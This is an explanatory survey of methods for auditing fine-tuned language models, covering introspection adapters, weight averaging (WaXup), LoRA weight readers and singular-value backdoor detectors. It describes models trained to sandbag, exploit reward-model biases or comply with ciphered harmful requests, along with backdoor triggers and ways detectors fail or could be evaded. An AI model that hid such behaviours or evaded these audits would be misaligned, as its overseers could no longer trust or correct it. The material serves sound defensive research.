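### Ciphers, reward hacking and sandbagging

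Three more tests used Llama models that were even less like the training set. In the first, the researchers trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher and to behave normally otherwise. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models might not notice such an attack, because the harmful training data is encrypted. The adapter's raw verbalization rate was between 7% and 28%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then condensed many of the reports into five guesses. One of the five was right in 57.8% of runs, and in at least one run for seven of the nine models. The reports described the models' failure to refuse harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher.

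One published set of five guesses illustrates the auditor's problem. The first guess is that the model downplays medical emergencies, a common false report from this adapter. The second correctly describes a model that complies with requests without ethical objections.

The second test used a model trained to exploit 52 known biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training. Over 100 questions, the trained model's answers disclosed 16 of these behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. The answers never mentioned the underlying goal of getting a high reward score.

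In the third test, the adapter had to detect sandbagging in two models from a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which ten other detection methods had failed. The reports didn't identify what these models did, but 33.0% of them mentioned some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of reports on AuditBench models that don't sandbag. This is weak evidence, since the two models may share some unrelated feature with the sandbagging models in the adapter's training set, and the researchers had no harmless Llama models for comparison.

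Shenoy and colleagues also tested whether an adapter can report a behaviour that the base model already had throughout the adapter's training. They took two AuditBench models as new base models, fine-tuned them further and trained adapters on the resulting models, never giving the original hidden behaviour as an answer. The adapters reported it 8% and 10% of the time. When the behaviour was introduced only after adapter training, the rates were 22% and 26%.

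### How much of the skill is in the adapter

Larger subject models give better reports. On held-out models from the training categories, the verbalization rate rose from 37.7% for Qwen3-0.6B to 77.3% for Qwen3-14B. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

More varied training also helps, but mostly with behaviours similar to those in training. For Qwen3-14B, training on seven categories instead of one raised the rate on held-out models from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then stopped rising. The number of models in each category seems to matter less. For Llama 3.3 70B, training on 40% of the models was enough to match the full set's result on AuditBench.

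Very small adapters work surprisingly well. A rank-1 LoRA in a single layer of Qwen3-14B achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Adding a single vector to the activations of one layer, much like the replacement that a commenter had proposed for DIT, raised the rate to 2.38 times the level without an adapter. A vector of a few thousand numbers can't contain descriptions of all these behaviours, so most of the information must already be in the fine-tuned model.

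Shenoy and colleagues found more direct signs of this in a model trained to add safety warnings to every sentence. They applied the logit lens, which converts activations into the words those activations most favour, to the model's middle layers. Words about hazards and protective gear appeared even without an adapter but faded before the last layers. With a rank-1 adapter in layer 20, the signal became stronger and reached the output. Adapters placed after the middle of the network did worse, perhaps because too few layers remained to turn the signal into an answer.

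### False reports

Shenoy and colleagues list a high false-positive rate as the first limitation of introspection adapters. On models with none of the trained behaviours, an adapter tends to report behaviours from the adapter's training set. The problem is especially bad on the base model.

Kutsyk and Zieliński measured this independently in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026). They applied the released Qwen3-14B adapter to seven models with hidden behaviours and one without, asking each model 100 questions and sampling five answers per question. A question counted as a hit if any of its five answers was right. The average hit rate was 0.39, but rates ranged from 1.00 on a model that slips French phrases into its English answers to 0.00 on one that switches to French completely after a trigger. The first model comes from the same family as the adapter's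 training data, and the adapter may have trained on it.

The adapter described a distinctive behaviour that the model didn't have in 59% of all answers. For the two behaviours that it missed almost entirely, the figure was at least 99%. The results also depended on how the subject model had learned its behaviour. For the French phrases, changing only the LoRA settings used in fine-tuning reduced the adapter's coverage from near-perfect to almost none. Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate reporting adapter for each suspect model, using that model's fine-tuning data. This raised the average hit rate to 0.66 and reduced false descriptions to 29%, but an auditor often won't have that data.

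Another weakness is that every training label describes a deliberately implanted behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety by accident. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* tests this case with 213 adapters from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The researchers measured how readily each fine-tuned model complied with harmful requests compared with its base model, and trained introspection adapters to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither. On new Qwen3-14B fine-tunes and familiar kinds of harm, a standard introspection adapter was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always giving the most common training answer. On unfamiliar kinds of harm, the adapter was right 47.0% of the time, slightly below that baseline's 48.4%.

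The same paper proposes an adapter that receives the outputs of the original weights and the weight diff separately at each layer. It scored 56.3% in the harder test, compared with 45.0% for a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. But the classifier beat both kinds of adapter on unfamiliar harms in models from the training set.

### How the plain method memorizes its training models

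Boëlle and colleagues trained an introspection adapter on 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' Qwen3-14B models, from seven categories, using only the supervised stage. Each training step used 32 examples, so by step 300 each model had appeared about 18 times. By then, the training loss had fallen below 0.01 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 99% for each correct token.

The verbalization rate on AuditBench peaked at about the same time and then declined slightly. With so few models, an adapter can learn to recognise each one and repeat its description, without getting better at describing changes it hasn't seen. Asking each model 100 different questions doesn't prevent this, because the model's correct description is the same for every question.

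### Averaging two fine-tuned models

WaXup (the name is a play on MiXup, a method that blends pairs of training images and their labels) makes new training models without any more fine-tuning. It averages the weights of two existing ones:

θ̃ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two fine-tuned models, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Both models started from the same base weights θ₀, so each can be written as θ₀ plus a weight diff δ, and the average is

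θ̃ = θ₀ + λδ₁ + (1 − λ)δ₂.

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.54 in the first fine-tuned model and 0.48 in the second, merging with λ = 0.5 gives 0.51, the base value plus half of each change. For LoRA adapters, the software has to average the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, because averaging the B and A matrices separately would create mixed terms such as B₁A₂, which combine the input directions of one adapter with the output directions of the other.

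In one example from the paper, the first model writes in metaphors of complete stillness, comparing every concept to a frozen lake or a motionless statue. The second briefly mentions someone whose surname begins with M. A language model combines the descriptions of these two behaviours into one sentence, and the adapter learns to output this sentence when attached to the merged model.

Averaging the weights of two networks trained from scratch usually produces a useless model, because the same position in each network can have a different role. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep its internal arrangement and differ from it only slightly. If the changes are small enough, their effects roughly add up, so an average containing half of each diff has roughly half of each effect. Earlier studies have found that models on the straight line between two such fine-tunes still work well,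 a property called linear mode connectivity, and blend their behaviours.

A behaviour might still become too weak at half strength, which would make the combined description partly wrong. In a separate test that rescaled single diffs, Boëlle and colleagues went no lower than 0.7 times the original size to make sure that each model kept its behaviour, and the 50/50 merges go below that.

For AuditBench, the researchers merged only models within the same category and left the heuristic-following models unmerged. This gave them 16,778 merged descriptions from the original 520 models. During training but not testing, the prompt included a hint that the merged model had two behaviours. The researchers suggest that the same augmentation could also help train weight readers such as *LoRAcles*.

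### Changed ranks, learning rates and noise

On two easier benchmarks, Boëlle and colleagues used a simpler training target. They kept the two original answers, y₁ and y₂, and took a weighted average of their losses, λℓ(y₁) + (1 − λ)ℓ(y₂), with a random λ for each merged model. They then tested whether the adapter still worked on models fine-tuned with other settings.

The first benchmark was DIT's hidden topics on Gemma 3 1B, which left little room to improve. The average score on the five-point scale rose from 4.73 to 4.76 for rank-1 models and from 4.62 to 4.67 for rank-64 models.

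The second used 987 ordinary language tasks, such as translating from Gujarati to Marathi. The 90 test models had learned from new data, but the adapter had already seen the descriptions of their tasks, so it only had to recognise a familiar task in a new model. On Gemma 3 1B, WaXup raised the score from 4.64 to 4.87 when the training and test models all had rank 16. When the training models had rank 1 and the test models had rank 64, WaXup raised it from 3.89 to 4.19. When the test models used a different learning rate or number of training epochs, adding more training models also improved WaXup's scores faster than the plain method's.

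To test whether any variation in the weights would have the same effect, they added random noise to each weight diff in proportion to its size. This barely changed the results, with scores of 4.64 and 4.67 at two noise levels. Multiplying each diff by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 raised the score to 4.80, which achieved about two thirds of WaXup's gain at that rank. But on AuditBench, rescaling only stopped the late decline and didn't raise the peak, so the benefit there seems to come from combining behaviours.

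### Absolute rates on AuditBench

WaXup raised the peak verbalization rate on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, averaged over six training runs, when merged models made up 75% of the training examples. Boëlle and colleagues also give each gain as a percentage of the plain method's rate, and the approximate rates below are calculated from the absolute and relative gains.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Plain method | WaXup |
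|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | SFT | 18% | 23% |
| Transcripts | KTO | 17% | 24% |
| Synthetic documents | SFT | 19% | 23% |
| Synthetic documents | KTO | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| All four | | 15% | 20% |

Even with WaXup, about four out of five reports fail to identify the hidden behaviour. The improvement requires longer training but no new fine-tuned models. The plain method peaks after about 300 steps, while WaXup is still improving after a full pass through the data, about 1,620 steps.

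On models trained with synthetic documents and KTO, the gain was only 0.36 points, and the plain adapter was barely better than no adapter. Neither the documents nor KTO alone can explain this, since the adapter did much better on models trained with only one of them. Boëlle and colleagues suspect that the combination is too different from anything in the adapter's training set. AuditBench's investigator agent did worst on a different group, the models trained with transcripts and KTO, where its success rate averaged 22.2% across tools.

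Averaging can only recombine behaviours that the training models already have, so Boëlle and colleagues see it as a supplement to a larger and more varied collection of fine-tuned models. They expect that closing the remaining gap will take fewer new models with WaXup than with the plain method.

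## Predicting facts about a LoRA adapter from its weights

A weight reader needs only the adapter file, whereas an introspection adapter needs the fine-tuned model to run and describe itself. Most weight readers for LoRA adapters output a label or a number rather than a description, such as the test accuracy the fine-tuned model will reach or the probability that someone has planted a backdoor in it. These answers are easy to grade, so they are a good test of how much a reader can learn from raw weights. They also make it easy to measure how much it hurts a reader's performance that many different files can store exactly the same change to the model.

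### One change, endlessly many files

A LoRA adapter stores the change to a matrix as two factors, B and A, but the model's behaviour depends only on their product. Take any invertible square matrix G whose width equals the adapter's rank, and replace B with BG and A with G⁻¹A. The product is

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = B(GG⁻¹)A = BA,

so the new file has the same effect as the old one. A change to the stored numbers that leaves the behaviour exactly the same is called a weight symmetry.

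With rank 1, G is a single number, so we can only multiply B by it and divide A by it. With higher ranks, G can also mix the stored directions. The table gives an example for a rank-2 change to a 3-by-3 matrix, where G is (1, 1; 0, 1) and its inverse is (1, −1; 0, 1). Semicolons separate the rows of each matrix.

| | Original file | File after applying G |
|---|---|---|
| B | (1, 0; 0, 2; 1, 1) | (1, 1; 0, 2; 1, 2) |
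| A | (3, 1, 0; 1, 1, 2) | (2, 0, −2; 1, 1, 2) |
| BA | (3, 1, 0; 2, 2, 4; 4, 2, 2) | (3, 1, 0; 2, 2, 4; 4, 2, 2) |

The top left entry of the product, for instance, is 1×3 + 0×1 = 3 for the original file and 1×2 + 1×1 = 3 for the other. In a rank-8 adapter, G has 64 entries, nearly any values for them leave the product unchanged, and each adapted matrix can have its own G. LoRA training starts from random numbers, so even if nobody applies G on purpose, two runs that learn almost the same change can store it in very different factors.

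Whole networks also have symmetries, and the survey of weight space learning by Han and colleagues lists several. The best studied is reordering. Swapping two hidden units in a feed-forward block, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the block computes. The 16 hidden units in the small transformer layer described at the start can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, and swapping the layer's two attention heads doubles that number. Each head also has a symmetry like the one in a LoRA adapter. Its attention pattern depends on the queries and keys only through their products, so multiplying the query matrix by G and the key matrix by the matching inverse leaves the pattern unchanged.

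Unlike separately trained models, adapters for one base model mostly don't have the reordering problem, because they all attach to the same matrices.

A naive reader takes the raw entries of B and A as input. It has to learn from examples that files with seemingly unrelated numbers can encode the same change and should get the same answer, but each training adapter shows it only one of the infinitely many versions of a change. Memorising the numbers in the training files is an easier way to reduce the training error, but it doesn't help on new adapters.

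### Readers that ignore the choice of factors

Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, were the first to study this problem at length. They trained about 8,000 adapters, most of them for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and compared five kinds of reader. One test was to predict how well a model's images would match their prompts. A plain neural network on the raw factors memorised the training adapters but barely generalised. Its error was 0.047 on the training adapters and 0.988 on new ones, while always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

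Their main remedy is a network called GL-net, whose structure makes G cancel out. GL-net multiplies B from the left by a learned matrix Φ and A from the right by a learned matrix Ψ, which shrinks the long sides of both factors to about 32. It then multiplies the two results together:

(ΦBG)(G⁻¹AΨ) = ΦBAΨ.

The resulting 32-by-32 matrix does not depend on G, and an ordinary network uses it to make the prediction. Training adjusts Φ and Ψ so that the matrix keeps the information the task needs.

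The other three readers use simpler fixes. One rotates each adapter's factors to match those of a template adapter, which removes part of the ambiguity. Another computes the full product BA, which is exact but takes a lot of computation for large models. The last uses only the singular values, which are the strengths of each pair of directions in an SVD.

| Reader | Traits of the celebrity in the training photos | Image classes in the training data | Number of those classes | Accuracy on science questions (R²) | Text sources in the training data |
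|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | 72.4% | 49.6% | 20.9% | 0.107 | 51.6% |
| Rotated factors | 87.2% | 87.8% | 35.2% | 0.965 | 55.0% |
| Singular values | 77.3% | 65.6% | 73.1% | 0.983 | 55.1% |
| Full product | 89.1% | 88.9% | 31.6% | 0.981 | 62.5% |
| GL-net | 91.3% | 90.4% | 46.8% | 0.987 | 60.5% |

The last two columns are for 2,000 adapters of Qwen2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. R² is the share of the variation that the reader explains. Singular values alone were enough to predict the accuracy of these models, and they were by far the best input for counting the image classes in the training data. They were much worse for identifying those classes. This makes sense because singular values measure how strong a change is and how many directions it uses, but not which ones. For example, replacing B with −B reverses the adapter's change to the model but leaves every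 singular value the same.

For the last column, the readers had to predict which of 19 sources of science questions had gone into the fine-tuning data. The best reader got 62.5% of these yes-or-no answers right, compared with about half for guessing. This result is discouraging for an auditor because the task is the closest to what an auditor would ask about what a language model has learned, though the test was hard because the sources were all quite similar.

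### W2T: computing a standard form first

GL-net handles the symmetry inside the network, which restricts the kinds of layers it can have. *W2T* ("Weight-to-Token"; Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the survey mentioned above, removes the symmetry before the adapter enters the network. It rewrites every adapter in a standard form that depends only on BA, so an ordinary transformer can process it.

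1. For each adapted matrix, the software applies QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions of length 1 and a small square matrix. This gives B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged.
2. It computes the SVD of the small matrix R₁R₂ᵀ, which for rank 8 is only 8 by 8. Multiplying the resulting directions by Q₁ and Q₂ gives the exact SVD of BA, without ever forming the large product.
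3. The result is a list of triplets, each with an output direction u, an input direction v and a strength σ, in order of strength. A fixed rule settles the signs, because flipping both u and v changes nothing.
4. Two learned layers compress u and v, and another combines them into one token. The strength then scales and shifts the token's entries.
5. A small transformer processes the tokens of each adapted matrix together and averages them, with more weight on stronger directions. This leaves one token per matrix.
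6. The software adds learned labels for the layer and the type of matrix, and a second transformer combines all these tokens into a single vector for the whole adapter. A final layer makes the prediction.

In the numerical example, steps 1 to 3 give the same directions and the same strengths, about 7.08 and 2.81, for both files. In tests on real adapters, the QR method took 0.78 milliseconds per matrix, compared with 73 milliseconds for a direct SVD of the full product.

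Han and colleagues built four large collections of rank-8 adapters that change only the query and value matrices. The image adapters are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the text adapters are for Llama-3.2-3B. They used 80% of each collection for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. For comparison, they trained GL-net and three standard networks on the raw factors.

| Each adapter learned from | Adapters | Fact to predict | Best raw-factor reader | GL-net | W2T |
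|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 photos of one celebrity | 10,177 | 40 traits, such as gray hair | 0.607 | 0.895 | 0.896 |
| One photo of a bird | 11,788 | 312 traits | 0.504 | 0.698 | 0.737 |
| One short text | 20,000 | Which of 28 emotions it expresses | 0.518 | 0.478 | 0.613 |
| A set of science questions | 10,000 | Test accuracy | 0.77 points off | 0.43 points off | 0.32 points off |

The scores in the first three rows are AUROCs, the chance that a reader scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. W2T and GL-net are practically tied on photos of celebrities, so either way of handling the symmetry works well enough there. When the researchers gave W2T the raw factors instead of the standard form, its scores fell almost to those of the raw-factor readers. They also rewrote test adapters with random choices of G. W2T's predictions hardly changed with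 the standard form but became unstable without it.

The results on text adapters are very uneven. W2T predicts test accuracy to within a third of a percentage point on average. But all 10,000 adapters in that collection were trained on the same questions and differed only in settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, so W2T may mostly be measuring how thoroughly each one was trained. On the emotion test, which depends on the content of the training data, its AUROC was 0.613, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to all 28 emotions, was 5.7 out of 100. Each of these adapters was trained on a single text, so its weights may have held little information about emotion.

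Han and colleagues also froze the version of W2T trained to predict accuracy on science questions and used its vectors to find adapters trained for the same task as a query adapter. They searched a pool of 1,296 adapters covering four tasks. On a ranking score where 100 is perfect, W2T averaged 65.7, compared with 44.0 for GL-net and 35.7 for a direct comparison of the raw weights. W2T scored highest, 99.1, on a harder set of science questions from the same source as its training task. On grade-school maths it scored 25.0, below the direct comparison's 33.4. Similarity search doesn't need a label for every kind of adapter, so it could help an auditor who has one known bad adapter and wants to find others like it.

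A reader trained on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked almost equally well on adapters for version 1.5, with an AUROC of 0.892. Because these are two versions of the same model, the result is little evidence of transfer between unrelated models.

In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress and reconstruct face adapters, using only the adapters themselves, without labels. Features such as glasses corresponded to directions in the compressed form, but a direction fitted to the raw weights produced similar edits. Most of these adapters had rank 1, which reduces G to a single number and may explain why the raw weights were so usable.

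Their paper also gives reason for caution about the test scores of all such readers. The 64,974 adapters in their source dataset represent only 9,256 different faces, and the researchers split the data by adapter. The training set can therefore contain near-copies of test adapters, which inflates the scores. W2T's celebrity collection avoids this by having only one adapter per person.

### Poisoned adapters and their singular values

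Anyone can upload a LoRA adapter to Hugging Face, including one that contains a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, look for such adapters without running them. They reason that a backdoor is a very simple rule, such as answering "HACKED" whenever the text contains "cf". A simple rule should need few directions in weight space, so one singular value should stand out more than in an ordinary adapter.

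The first version of their detector adds up the changes to the four attention matrices in layer 21 and computes five numbers:

- the largest singular value;
- the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared singular values);
- the largest singular value's share of their sum, which is 7.08/(7.08 + 2.81), or 0.72, in the numerical example;
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low if a few of them dominate;
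- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high if a few entries are extreme.

The detector compares each number with its average over 400 clean adapters, then combines these comparisons using a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability). In one poisoned adapter, the largest singular value had a share of 0.92, compared with an average of 0.65 for clean adapters.

The researchers trained 500 rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, 400 clean and 100 poisoned. In the poisoned adapters' training data, 1%, 3% or 5% of the examples were poisoned. On a test set of 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters, the detector correctly classified 49 of the clean ones and 48 of the poisoned ones.

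A later version computes the five numbers separately for each of the four matrices, giving a signature of 20 numbers. This signature perfectly separated the held-out clean and poisoned adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but each family needed its own calibration with labelled adapters. The family of the base model affects these statistics more than poisoning does, so there is no universal signature of a poisoned adapter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation, on another set of adapters, using little more than the size of BA.

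One experiment in the later version came closer to reading the content of the backdoor. The researchers took the strongest output direction in layer 21 of the Llama adapters and listed the 20 tokens it most favoured. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, a token from the "HACKED" family ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, it was usually missing from the list, as it was for clean adapters. This method can recover the output word of a strong enough backdoor, but not its trigger.

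### New attacks

The near-perfect scores come from tests in which the detector had already seen the same kinds of attack. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on attacks missing from the detectors' training data, using PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 adapters. In its four main attacks, the trigger is an inserted sentence, a rare word, a sentence structure or a writing style.

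The five-number detector failed. Its average AUROC was 0.48 when trained on one attack and tested on another, and 0.47 when trained on three and tested on the fourth. The unfamiliar attacks can't fully explain this, because the detector scored only 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 on the three attacks for which the paper gives clear scores for training and testing on the same attack.

The detector was therefore a poor fit for these adapters in general. They were trained on a different model, Llama-2-7B, have a rank of 256 instead of 16, and change only the query and value matrices. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had warned in the first version of their paper that a high rank lets a backdoor spread over more directions and look more like ordinary fine-tuning. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test the 20-number signature, which might do better.

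Their own detector, Z-PEFT, keeps much more detail. For every attention head in every layer, it computes 16 statistics of the singular values of each of three matrices: the change to the queries, the change to the values, and the sum of the two. For Llama-2-7B, this gives about 49,000 numbers, which again go into a logistic regression. When one attack was left out of training, Z-PEFT's AUROC on that attack ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. PEFTGuard, an earlier detector that reads the whole matrices, averaged 0.84 after a day of training. So singular values can contain signs of poisoning that carry over to new attacks, but five numbers from one layer were too few to capture them.

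Z-PEFT can also fail on kinds of adapters that were missing from its training data. On adapters with toxic backdoors trained on Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, its AUROC was 1.00 when it had trained on similar adapters and 0.64 when it had not. On adapters made with AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that gives some matrices a higher rank than others, its AUROC was 0.26 when the training data contained none. This means that it usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than poisoned ones, and a user would get no warning of the error.

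None of these tests includes an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could add a term to the training loss that spreads the backdoor over many directions. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, a later attack that blends weights has made PEFTGuard ineffective.

### Reading the training objective

Beyond backdoors, Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, asked whether an adapter's weights reveal what kind of behaviour its training rewarded. He made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten were healthy adapters, trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Others were trained using DPO with the preferences reversed, so that the model learned to prefer either harmful or unhelpful answers. Another ten were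 not trained but computed directly from differences between activations.

A classifier perfectly separated the harmful-answer adapters from the unhelpful-answer ones, though the test set had only five adapters. The comparison is fair because the two groups had the same training settings and differed only in their data. The classifier needed the shape and direction of the weight changes, including how closely each adapter's main directions matched those of the healthy adapters. The size of the changes didn't help. The classifier also perfectly separated healthy adapters from DPO adapters, but this is less impressive because it could have done so by recognising the training method.

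Paul then tested a classifier trained on healthy and DPO adapters on the adapters he had computed from activations. It rated all of them as healthier than every DPO adapter, even though they had broken the model so badly that it could no longer produce coherent text. As with Z-PEFT and AdaLoRA, the classifier had learned what damage from one method looks like, and adapters made with another method showed the reverse pattern.

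Paul also compared the classifier's scores with how often the models complied with harmful requests. The models trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% of these requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the healthy models. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the score and harmful compliance was 0.72. The classifier also flagged the models trained to prefer unhelpful answers, but they complied only slightly more often than the healthy ones, at 15.3%. A high score meant that the model had changed in a way the classifier detected, but the change was not always dangerous.

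### Labels and scores in an audit

The most realistic use of these readers is to choose which adapters to examine more closely, since they take little compute and need no prompts or guess about the trigger. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 adapters, 100 of them poisoned, and a detector performs as well as the five-number version did on its own test set, catching 96% of the poisoned adapters and wrongly flagging 2% of the clean ones. It would flag 96 poisoned adapters and 1,998 clean ones. Only about one in 22 flagged adapters would be poisoned, but the site could run slower tests on about 2,100 adapters instead of 100,000.

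Those slower tests would have to start almost from nothing, because the label "poisoned" doesn't identify the trigger or what the model does when it appears, and a predicted accuracy doesn't show what else the model learned. The researcher also fixes the possible answers in advance, so a reader trained on 28 emotions has no label for an adapter that makes a model flatter its users or invent citations. For each new question, someone has to label a new collection of adapters and train another reader.

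A language model can take any question and answer in its own words. *LoRAcles* gives such a model the same kind of SVD components that W2T uses. This handles the symmetry, but leaves the harder problem of turning directions into a description.

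## LoRAcles: a language model that takes LoRA weights as input

A LoRAcle is a weight reader that works much like an activation oracle, except that it receives directions from a weight change instead of activations. De Schamphelaere, Bauer, Nanda and Ong introduced it in *LoRAcles* (2026). The paper appeared at an ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability, although Swadha and colleagues cite it as a NeurIPS paper.

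The project has released many versions of the interpreter on Hugging Face, mostly for the base model Qwen3-14B. The model cards describe each version's training and give its test scores, which vary a lot. These scores are for development versions and may differ from the paper's final results.

### How the adapter gets into the interpreter

The *LoRAcle* model card for a Qwen3-Coder-30B version includes the code for the whole input path. The procedure below uses the dimensions of Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers.

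1. For each adapted matrix, the software computes the SVD of the change BA and keeps the 16 strongest pairs of directions. As in W2T, this removes the weight symmetry.
2. It keeps only one direction from each pair, the one that lies in the residual stream. Five of the seven matrices in a layer take the residual stream as input: the query, key and value matrices, and two matrices that expand the vector in the feed-forward block. For these, the software keeps the input directions. The other two matrices write to the residual stream, so it keeps their output directions. Each direction then has 5,120 numbers, the same width as a token's vector.
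3. It puts the directions in a fixed order. The strongest direction of each of the 40 × 7 = 280 matrices comes first, layer by layer, then the second strongest of each, and so on. An adapter becomes 16 × 280 = 4,480 vectors.
4. The prompt begins with a sentence explaining that the following block encodes a weight update. Then come 16 groups, with the headings "SVD 0" to "SVD 15", each containing 280 question marks as placeholders. The user's question comes last.
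5. After the interpreter's second layer, the software adds each direction at its placeholder, scaled to the length of the vector already there, as in an activation oracle. The interpreter then writes its answer.

The interpreter is a frozen copy of the base model with its own rank-256 LoRA adapter, which is the only part that is trained.

Within a group, only a placeholder's position shows which layer and matrix its direction comes from. For example, the third question mark in every group stands for the first layer's value matrix. W2T adds a learned label for each layer and matrix type, but a LoRAcle has to learn from its training examples what each position stands for.

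The input leaves out a lot of information. In the 3-by-3 example used earlier to explain weight symmetry, the strongest pair of directions has a strength of 7.08, and its input direction is (0.72, 0.42, 0.55). If BA were the change to a query matrix, the LoRAcle would receive this input direction but not the output direction or the strength. The lengths of the stored vectors record the strengths, but the code rescales every vector before adding it, so only the order from strongest to weakest remains. The signs of the directions are also arbitrary, so BA and −BA produce the same input even though they change the model in opposite ways.

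The missing halves probably matter most to an auditor. The interpreter receives a set of directions that the changed matrices respond to and a set that they write, but not the links between them. It might therefore detect signs of a trigger and of a harmful behaviour, but not that the trigger leads to the behaviour.

### Tests with the wrong adapter

The Qwen3-Coder-30B version was put through a wrong-adapter test on 181 held-out adapters. The test measured the interpreter's loss on the correct answer when it received the adapter's own directions, random vectors, or a different adapter's directions.

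| Input | Average loss per answer token |
|---|---|
| The adapter's own directions | 1.80 |
| Random vectors | 2.49 |
| Another adapter's directions | 2.68 |

The right directions give a loss 0.69 lower than random vectors do, which makes each token of the correct answer about twice as likely on average. The wrong adapter does worse than random vectors because the interpreter describes the wrong training data instead of giving a generic answer.

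Some versions failed this test at first. The account ceselder, which has published many of the project's models, describes one such failure in *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, a model for Olmo-3.1-32B. When the directions were added at the usual length, the interpreter could not detect them, and its loss was the same with the right and wrong adapters. Olmo's attention blocks read the residual stream without normalising it first, so the usual length gave too weak a signal. Doubling the length produced a gap of 0.54 between the two losses.

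Another version was trained on adapters with ranks from 1 to 32. ceselder reports in *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* that this version also ignored the directions at first and identified none of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench. Scaling the training adapters differently according to their rank solved the problem. ceselder attributes the problem to the directions' magnitudes, which had varied by a factor of 32, but this explanation seems incomplete because the software normalises the directions before adding them. The different scaling may also have changed how well the training adapters learned their material.

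### Labels from web documents

For DIT and the introspection adapters, someone had to choose each behaviour and produce data to teach it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues instead start with existing web pages, which are in practically unlimited supply. They train a LoRA adapter on a small set of documents from a pretraining corpus, then train the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents when given the adapter. A language model writes the questions and answers from the documents, so nobody has to invent a behaviour or label a model by hand.

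The dataset released with *LoRAcles* has about 27,600 training examples, plus 175 for validation and another 175 held back for preference training. In one example, the adapter had trained on a web article about living with asthma:

| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Documents | One article, which among other things advises against sweeping the house |
| Adapter training | Learning rate 0.00038, three epochs |
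| Question | "Briefly: what was the given model trained to know or do?" |
| Answer | Practical advice on managing asthma, including how to use an inhaler and why to mop instead of sweeping |

Each adapter in the dataset was trained on 1 to 22 documents, with a learning rate between 0.0003 and 0.001, for one, two or three epochs (passes through the documents). This variation should help the interpreter handle adapters that other people have trained with a wide range of settings. The dataset has eight types of question, including yes-or-no questions and requests for a short phrase, a list or a very detailed description.

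Some questions are about particular facts, which makes them easier to answer without the weights. One is about which molecular structures and proteins matter for DNA repair, and a base model could answer a fair amount of it from general knowledge. Another names the Angelfish Blue Hole, an underwater cave in the Bahamas, which reveals the topic. This is another reason to run the test with the wrong adapter, which shows how much of the answer came from the question alone.

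The labels also describe what was in the documents, which may be more than the adapter learned. For the Qwen3-Coder-30B version, each training adapter had rank 16 and trained for only 16 gradient steps. Such a short run might leave a strong trace of asthma in the weights but very little about mopping. The LoRAcle still has to produce the sentence about mopping to get a low loss, and when the weights don't contain that detail, its best option is a likely guess. Training may therefore encourage some of the invented details in its answers.

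### Scores on AuditBench

De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that LoRAcles achieve the best results so far on AuditBench, even though models that flatter users or invent citations are very different from web pages about asthma or sinkholes.

The model cards report both the share of subject models for which at least one of several answers is right and the share of all answers that are right. The second measure corresponds to the verbalization rate for introspection adapters. All results in this table are for the 56 Qwen3-14B models.

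| LoRAcle version | At least one right answer | All answers |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 training adapters, from the scaling test | 30.4% | 9.8% |
| 25,000 training adapters with varying ranks | 48.2% | 13.1% |
| Starting version for the persona tests | 51.8% | |
| The same, plus 11,000 persona adapters | 72.8% | |
| Extra supervised training and reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 56.0% |

WaXup identified the hidden behaviour in about 20% of answers on the same 56 models, and the plain introspection adapter did so in about 15%. By this measure, the first two LoRAcles in the table did worse than either, while the last did far better.

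*blessed_run_2* (ceselder, 2026) describes the final stage of training for this version, which dates from April 2026. In each cycle, the LoRAcle wrote 16 answers to each of 16 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers, and training made those that scored above the average for their prompt more likely. The released version is the model after 24 cycles, or only 384 prompts and 6,144 answers.

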